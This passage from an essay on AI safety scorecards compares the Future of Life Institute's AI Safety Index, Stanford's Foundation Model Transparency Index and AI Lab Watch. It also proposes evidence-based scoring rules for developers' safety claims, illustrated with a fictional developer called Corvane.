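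The fall from 58 to 40 may partly reflect the team's decision to change the indicators for the first time and add four companies. Comparing each company's scores removes the effect of the additions but not of the new indicators. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Meta was one of seven companies that submitted reports on their own models in 2025, while the index team had to prepare the report on Mistral. Some of Mistral's fall, but not Meta's, may therefore come from information that the company could have supplied and the team couldn't find.

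A high score on this index is evidence of openness and little else. A developer gets the same point for publishing its wages whether they are very low or generous, and it gets the point for a false figure too, unless somebody notices that it is false. Readers can use Anthropic's and xAI's scores to compare how much each reveals about how it builds models, but not to determine whether either ran its safety tests.

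AI Lab Watch shows how one scorecard's evidence can end up in another. Stein-Perlman kept a list of companies' published technical safety research, which the Future of Life Institute used for its existential safety domain. The institute's staff added newer papers and companies that the list didn't cover, because Stein-Perlman had last updated the site in September 2025. Such a list leaves out research that companies keep private, and it can't show whether anyone used the published work to make a model safer.

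### How the scorecards compare with an appraisal

The Transparency Index comes close to meeting ISO/IEC 33002's requirement that each rating be traceable to its evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the index's team released the scoring protocol and the data on all 100 indicators with the first edition, so a company could dispute a single point. SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks are similarly traceable. Wang and colleagues used a detailed written rubric, which at least lets critics dispute the criteria.

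Readers of the AI Safety Index can see the evidence and the average grade, but they can't trace how one led to the other, because the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights. Meta, for example, could read the reviewers' published comments on its D+ for risk assessment but couldn't work out which indicators had lowered the grade most.

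One strength of the AI Safety Index is that several experts grade each company, which should reduce the effect of any one person's quirks. For the first edition of the Transparency Index, two researchers scored every indicator separately and then settled their differences. AI Lab Watch has a single author, so his standards may be consistent, but nobody can measure how much another careful grader would have disagreed.

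Having several graders helps readers much more if they can see how far the graders agreed. A C in the AI Safety Index could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F, and these would justify very different amounts of confidence. Without naming reviewers, the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain, or a measure of agreement such as kappa.

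Neither index reports a margin of error, and the AI Safety Index gives overall scores to two decimal places. If five people graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a single step, from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the entire gap between Z.ai (fifth, 0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (sixth, 0.87). OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to a boundary that it is listed as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of the same report. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is far too large for such small differences in grading to explain, so the broad groups are much more reliable than the order within them.

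### Pressure to disclose, and the price of candour

Scorecard makers have a good answer to much of this criticism. They can't demand internal records, and if they waited for access they would publish almost nothing. A public comparison can also change what companies reveal. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team measures transparency partly to increase it.

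There is decent evidence that scorecards got developers to disclose more for a while. In their reports for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not previously made public. This is better evidence than the rise in the average score, because the list of companies had changed. But the pressure can wear off. Six of the thirteen companies scored in 2025 did not submit a report. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's index for the first time since that index began.

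Pressure from customers may lead AI developers to disclose more than scorecards do. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business buyers may insist on knowing what they are paying for, although these companies could differ from the rest in other ways too.

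Unverified disclosures still help a scorer if they are specific enough for other evidence to contradict them. Scoring them becomes a problem when a company can gain points just by writing better or lose points for being honest.

OpenAI told the institute in its survey answers that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. The institute criticised this and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify when their outside tests took place, and neither received that recommendation. Meta answered that its outside tests came first. The institute overlooked this in its summary and described OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order.

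OpenAI also admitted that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. The institute urged it to make such a commitment. Google DeepMind answered the same question by quoting its framework, which says it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments in some circumstances. That commitment would be very hard to break, yet the institute's recommendations for Google DeepMind don't mention notification.

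OpenAI's candid answers don't seem to have badly hurt its grade. It got a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute named it the leader in that domain for its broad tests and its work with outside evaluators. It might have scored higher if it had left the awkward questions blank, but nobody outside the institute can tell because the individual grades are secret. Its answers did draw public criticism that the silent companies avoided, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise silence on the next survey. A scorer can remove this incentive by never giving a blank answer more credit than an honest bad one.

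## Scoring a developer's claims step by step

It helps to fix the scoring rules before reading a developer's claims, because a scorer who decides how far to believe each claim while reading will probably favour the company with the best writers. No standards body has issued rules for scoring AI developers' safety claims, so the procedure below is a proposal. It combines parts of software appraisal with fixes for problems in the existing scorecards, and nobody has tried it on real companies.

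1. Publish the list of practices, the scoring rule and the weights before looking at any company, and say which practices are critical.
2. Turn each claim into a statement that could prove false, with a model and dates.
3. Score what the developer promises, what it discloses and what it does in separate columns.
4. List the records that each practice should have left, ask for them, and offer a secure way to show them.
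5. Set aside evidence that has expired, then mark each practice as shown, not done, not shown, not rated or not applicable.
6. Have two people grade alone before they compare notes.
7. Send the draft to the developer so that it can correct factual errors.
8. Publish the score with a range and the developer's reply.

ISO/IEC already requires process assessors to work from a process, documented in advance, that names the methods for rating practices and combining the ratings. A scorer who chooses the weights after seeing the results can easily put a favourite first without meaning to.

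The separate columns matter because companies' rankings depend on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues, who read only safety frameworks, put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). They note that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's written commitments were more explicit, but other scorecards also count work such as published safety research and model cards. Both results can be right, but a reader who sees only one blended number can't tell what it measures.

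### Three rules for a claim without records

Under a no-credit rule, a developer gets nothing for a practice until it produces evidence. Wang and colleagues used a version of this rule in their study of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if a company's public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A company got zero on an indicator if the researchers found no document or found one that proved too little.

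The best argument for this rule is that the developer already has the records and can produce them far more easily than anyone else can find them. The rule is also easy to explain, and developers can't gain points under it just by writing well. Its main fault is that a precise claim that a former employee could contradict scores zero, the same as saying nothing. It can also be unfair. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on them.

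An evidence cap is the highest score a claim can receive, given the kind of evidence supporting it. The caps below are suggestions.

| Best evidence for the practice | Most it can earn |
|---|---|
| None, or wording that nothing could contradict | 0 |
| A specific, dated statement by the developer | 25 |
| The developer's own records from the releases in question | 60 |
| Those records, confirmed by a source the developer doesn't control | 100 |

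The practice's score is the lower of its cap and the score it would deserve if the claim were true. A developer with confirmed records of outside tests on two of its four releases gets 50, and one that only says it tested all four gets 25. A scorer could raise the cap slightly, perhaps to 35, for a statement that would be illegal if false or that damages the developer. These numbers are as arbitrary as the pass marks in the 1987 questionnaire, which is another reason to publish them first.

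With a cap, a developer benefits from each improvement in its evidence, and two graders can apply it without agreeing on how honest the industry is. But a cap ignores useful background knowledge, such as how common a practice is and whether this developer has told the truth before.

Under a probability rule, a scorer can use that knowledge to estimate how likely it is that the practice exists, then revise the estimate as evidence comes in. A developer with a good record can make its strongest case under this rule. Suppose outsiders have checked ten of its earlier claims and found all ten true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rough estimate, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 11 out of 12, or about a 92% chance that the next claim is true. It would be odd to treat this developer like one that nobody has ever checked.

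Such a record is useful evidence, but it is easy to overrate. The ten claims that outsiders checked were probably the easy ones, and a company can be truthful about ten practices that take little effort and still mislead people about the one that would delay a launch. Each developer also has to earn this trust through its own record, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. The 92% figure also applies only to a single practice. If four practices each have a 92% chance of existing, independently, the chance that all four exist is about 71%.

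The no-credit rule fits decisions where misplaced trust would be disastrous, such as whether to excuse a company from an inspection. It also fits an index that measures only disclosure. Probabilities suit an insurer, an investor or a regulator deciding whom to inspect first, who must act on incomplete information and don't need to publish their estimates. For a public scorecard, the evidence cap is usually best, mainly because of how companies would respond to published probabilities.

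### The likelihood ratio

The probability rule depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one possibility over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the practice exists) ÷ P(evidence, if it doesn't)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence tells the scorer nothing. To use the ratio, the scorer converts the starting probability into odds, by dividing the chance that the practice exists by the chance that it doesn't, and multiplies:

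new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are assumed. Before hearing from the developer, the scorer gives the practice a 0.50 probability of existing, which is odds of 1. Developers with the practice claim to have it 95% of the time, and developers without it make the same claim 60% of the time. The ratio for a claim is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by this ratio gives new odds of 1.58, so the probability rises to 1.58 ÷ 2.58, or about 0.61.

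If the developer says nothing, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, and the probability falls to about 0.11. Silence changes the estimate much more than the claim does, because under these assumptions almost every developer with the practice would have mentioned it.

Suppose the developer then produces a release record. Developers with the practice could do this 80% of the time, and developers without it 20% of the time, perhaps by passing off a file from another project. The ratio is 4, which raises the probability that the practice exists from 0.61 to about 0.86. Suppose an independent check then supports the claim, which would happen 90% of the time if the practice existed and 15% of the time if it didn't. This ratio of 6 raises the probability to about 0.97.

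The next table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Silence | Claim | Claim and record | Claim, record and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Starting probability 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Starting probability 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 90% of developers without the practice claim it | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
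| 20% of developers without the practice claim it | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Only 70% of developers with the practice claim it | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Record has a ratio of 2 and the check a ratio of 3 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

When a developer offers only a claim, the estimated probability that it has the practice ranges from 0.28 to 0.86, depending mostly on the scorer's assumptions. A record and a check narrow the range to between 0.90 and 0.99, so two scorers who strongly disagree about how honest AI companies are can still reach similar conclusions. The table also shows that silence can be weak evidence that a developer lacks the practice. If three in ten developers with the practice never mention it, silence lowers the probability only to 0.43.

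Multiplying the ratios works only if each one is estimated given the evidence already counted. Suppose the safety team writes in the system card that outsiders tested the model, and the head of the team repeats this in an interview. Counting both statements at 1.58 would raise the probability to 0.71. But once the team has published the claim, its head will repeat it whether or not it is true, so the interview has a ratio of about 1 and the probability should stay at 0.61. Making this mistake with ten statements from the same team would raise the probability to 0.99, higher than a release record and an independent check could.

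The same caution applies to outside checks. A reviewer who read only the release record that the developer supplied can confirm that it looks right but adds little new evidence. The full ratio of 6 is reasonable only if the reviewer found something the record's author did not control, such as the outside tester's own copy of the results.

### One invented developer under all three rules

Corvane is a fictional developer. The scorer is interested in four of its practices.

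| Practice | Corvane's written promise | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test every model before release | It will use outside testers "as appropriate" | System cards name the testers. The scorer has seen the test logs, and the testers confirm them. |
| The safety group reads the results before each release | A firm rule with a named officer in charge | Corvane says it followed the rule but has shown no records. |
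| Only approved staff can reach the model weights | A general commitment to good security | Nothing. Corvane left the question blank. |
| Staff review every alarm about internal AI agents within a day | A firm rule with a deadline | Corvane admits that staff left alarms unread for three weeks in May. |

The scores below run from 0 to 100, with probabilities shown as percentages. The scores for promises and disclosure are simply plausible grades.

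| Practice | Promise | Disclosure | Practice: no credit | Practice: evidence cap | Practice: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 25 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Safety group reads results | 90 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 61 |
| Access to weights | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| Review of alarms | 75 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 60 | 54 | 25 | 31 | 62 |

The first two probabilities come from the worked example. For access to the weights, the scorer starts at 0.90, because the weights are a developer's most valuable property and almost any company would restrict them. The developer's silence lowers the estimate to 0.87. The scorer assumes that half of careful developers say nothing about their security, compared with 70% of careless ones. For the alarms, the scorer assumes that one in ten developers that missed some would admit it, and that one in a thousand that missed none would wrongly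 say they had. The developer's admission therefore lowers the estimated chance that staff reviewed every alarm on time from 50% to 1%.

Corvane's weakest promise in its framework is on outside testing, even though that is the practice it has the best evidence for. Someone who read only the framework would therefore tell Corvane to improve its outside testing, which it can already prove it does.

The no-credit rule gives zero to an unsupported claim, a blank and an admitted failure. With a cap, the claim earns more than the other two. The probabilities differ for all four practices, and they rank access to the weights above the safety group's reading, which reverses their order under the cap. Corvane has said nothing about access to the weights but has made a specific claim about the safety group's reading. The reversal depends entirely on the starting figure of 0.90. If the scorer had started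 at 0.50, access to the weights would have scored 42 and come third.

Published probabilities would also encourage Corvane to hide things. If it had left the question about alarms blank, the scorer would have given it 11 under the usual assumptions about silence, instead of the 1 it got for its confession. If it had lied and said that staff reviewed every alarm, it would have got 61. With a cap, the blank and the confession both get 0, and the confession also earns credit for disclosure. The lie would still earn 25 until someone exposed it. To deter lying, a scorer could announce that any developer caught in a false statement will get nothing for its unsupported claims for the next two years.

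### "Not shown" and "not done"

A practice is "not done" if there is evidence against it, such as Corvane's admission about the alarms. It is "not shown" if the developer had a fair chance to produce evidence and didn't. Both score 0 under the no-credit rule, but readers need to know which one applies, because the developer could still resolve a "not shown" by producing a document.

Scorers should also ask again when they find a gap in the evidence. Appraisers using the Software Engineering Institute's method keep an inventory of the evidence for each practice. Where it is missing or unclear, they request more documents or ask particular people specific questions. A scorer with limited time can do the same and skip further questions about practices that already have enough evidence.

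A developer can abuse the label "not rated", which is for records it had good reason to withhold. If Corvane persuaded the scorer to mark access to the weights as "not rated" and leave it out of the average, its no-credit score would rise from 25 to 33 without any new evidence. The scorer should print the number of unrated practices beside the score and never exclude a critical practice.

Not every practice applies to every company. In the White House study, fourteen of the sixteen companies got full credit for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-made audio and images. But only eight made models that produce audio or images, and the other eight got full credit because they had nothing to mark. A "not applicable" label would have kept those points out of their totals.

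A scorer should also record contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did this to treat all companies consistently, and they were open about it. But a scorer who wants to know what a company does on balance has to lower the score for contrary evidence.

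### When evidence expires

As time passes, a test log from March becomes weaker evidence that the company still runs such tests, though it remains evidence that the March test took place. Stelling and colleagues faced this problem with Anthropic, which had described open-ended attempts to find flaws in its models in 2022. They couldn't tell whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment that had ended, which was one of their reasons for scoring only the current frameworks.

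Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and that the more often something changes, the more often it should be reviewed. They suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year and events such as releases as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems continuously. A scorer could use this to set expiry dates, and the time limits below are suggestions.

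| Evidence about current practice | Expires when | Or, at the latest, after |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a filter or monitor is running | Someone changes its settings | 1 month |
| Test results for a model | The developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards | 6 months |
| Review of security or of release decisions | The company reorganises the work or has a serious incident | 12 months |

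A developer can change its model slightly every week, so the scorer also has to decide which changes are big enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this. Until there is one, the developer should list the changes, and the scorer should ask who decided those changes didn't need a new test.

Under the probability rule, the estimate can decline gradually. Suppose a practice has a 10% chance each quarter of stopping without announcement. If the scorer was 97% sure of it in January, the probability that it still exists a year later is 64%, only slightly higher than the probability given to an unsupported claim in the worked example.

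### Failures that an average hides

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic received a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for AI at least as capable as humans. An F in that domain would have lowered its average over the six domains by only about 0.2, from 2.66 to roughly 2.4, and left its overall grade at C+.

Corvane's figures have the same problem. Its average probability of 62% is the share of the four practices the scorer expects to find in place. If the practices are independent, the chance that all four are in place is only about 0.5%, because the probability for the alarms is so low. An average is a sensible summary when one practice can make up for another, but good outside testing can't make up for ignored alarms if the danger comes from an agent that no outsider has tested.

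The scorer could instead make the overall score equal the lowest score on any critical practice. With so little evidence available today, nearly every developer would get a zero and would have no reason to improve anything except its worst area. A better compromise is to cap the overall score, for example at 50, until a developer has demonstrated every critical practice. A company with three scores of 100 and a zero for a critical practice would then get 50 instead of 75.

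The ceiling has to apply whether the developer doesn't follow the critical practice, hasn't shown that it does, or hasn't been rated on it. If the ceiling applied only to proven failures, developers would do better by concealing them. A developer that has failed should be able to raise its score again, so the ceiling should lift once the developer has shown that the practice has worked for a reasonable period, perhaps six months.

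### Two graders, a range and a right of reply

Two people should grade every practice before either sees the other's result. In the White House study, two researchers did this for all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but with only two possible scores, graders will agree fairly often by chance. If each gave points about as often as the final scores suggest, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was around 0.5, which most people would call moderate.

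The researchers settled the other 117 cases by discussion, much of which was probably useful because they made the criteria more precise as they went. Still, 117 disagreements come to about seven indicators per company, or 24 percentage points, which is more than the 17-point gap between OpenAI in first place and Amazon and Meta in joint fifth. A scorer should publish the level of agreement from before the discussion, because it is the best indication of what a different pair of graders might have concluded. Brundage and colleagues also want agreement between auditors to be one measure of an audit's quality.

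Missing evidence usually creates more uncertainty than disagreement does, and the scorer can show that uncertainty as a range. The scorer calculates the bottom of the range by assuming that every practice marked "not shown" is absent, and the top by assuming that they all exist and work. Corvane's published result might read "31, with a range of 25 to 75; one practice not done, two not shown". A reader can see that Corvane could be much better than its score and that half of the information the scorer wanted is missing. If two developers' ranges overlap, the scorer can say which has shown more but not which is safer.

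The developer should see the draft before anyone else does. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set points in an audit to correct factual errors and supply missing context, and recording their objections and how the auditors dealt with them. The Future of Life Institute publishes an address for corrections to its index, but corrections after publication come too late for most readers. OpenAI's printed survey answer, for example, referred to Google's models, which OpenAI would probably have noticed within a minute of reading a draft.

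The scorer could give the developer two weeks to comment on the evidence and the labels, but not to negotiate the grades. Any new records would have to meet the same standard as the old ones, so a memo written during those two weeks could not support a practice by itself. The scorer would publish the developer's reply and a list of what changed because of it, so readers could see whether every change favoured the developer. ISO/IEC already requires assessment reports to include a version number and a change history, and a scorecard could easily do the same.

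### Large firms and paperwork

The objection that evidence rules favour large firms has some support. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Most of the six are very large, and big companies have lawyers and compliance staff to produce documents. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Apple came last with 13%, while Anthropic, with far fewer employees, came second with 80%.

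Much of the disadvantage disappears if the scorer asks for evidence in proportion to the work. The Software Engineering Institute expected a much less detailed task list from one person doing two weeks of maintenance than from a hundred people building a new product over several years. A start-up that releases one model a year needs one set of test logs, and a founder's email delaying a launch can be as good as committee minutes. Under Stelling and colleagues' scoring rules, a company can also earn full marks on some criteria by using good outside evaluators instead of running its own evaluations.

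The cost of independent confirmation is harder to deal with, because an audit that costs several hundred thousand dollars burdens a small company much more than it burdens Google. Scorers can reduce that burden by accepting cheaper confirmation, such as a letter from the outside tester, and funders could pay for checks on companies that can't afford them. But scorers shouldn't lower the standard for critical practices, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company builds it, and its weights may be easier to steal.

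The second objection is that developers will learn to produce paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that rigid audit standards could turn into box-ticking that misses the real risks. They cite Goodhart's law, that people who have to meet a target work on the measurement and neglect what it was supposed to measure. Some software firms have earned impressive ratings and still written bad code.

A scorer can make this less likely by preferring records that staff would have created anyway for use inside the company, such as test logs, access lists and messages in which people argue about a release. A forty-page "evidence summary" written for the scorer should earn no more credit than any other statement by the developer. The scorer can also give no credit for volume and choose which releases to examine only after the developer's deadline for submitting its list.

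Engineers will still waste some time looking for old approval emails when they could be testing models, which is a good reason to ask about fewer things. A scorer would probably learn more about a developer from records of four important practices, taken from releases the scorer picked, than from its communications team's answers to forty questions.
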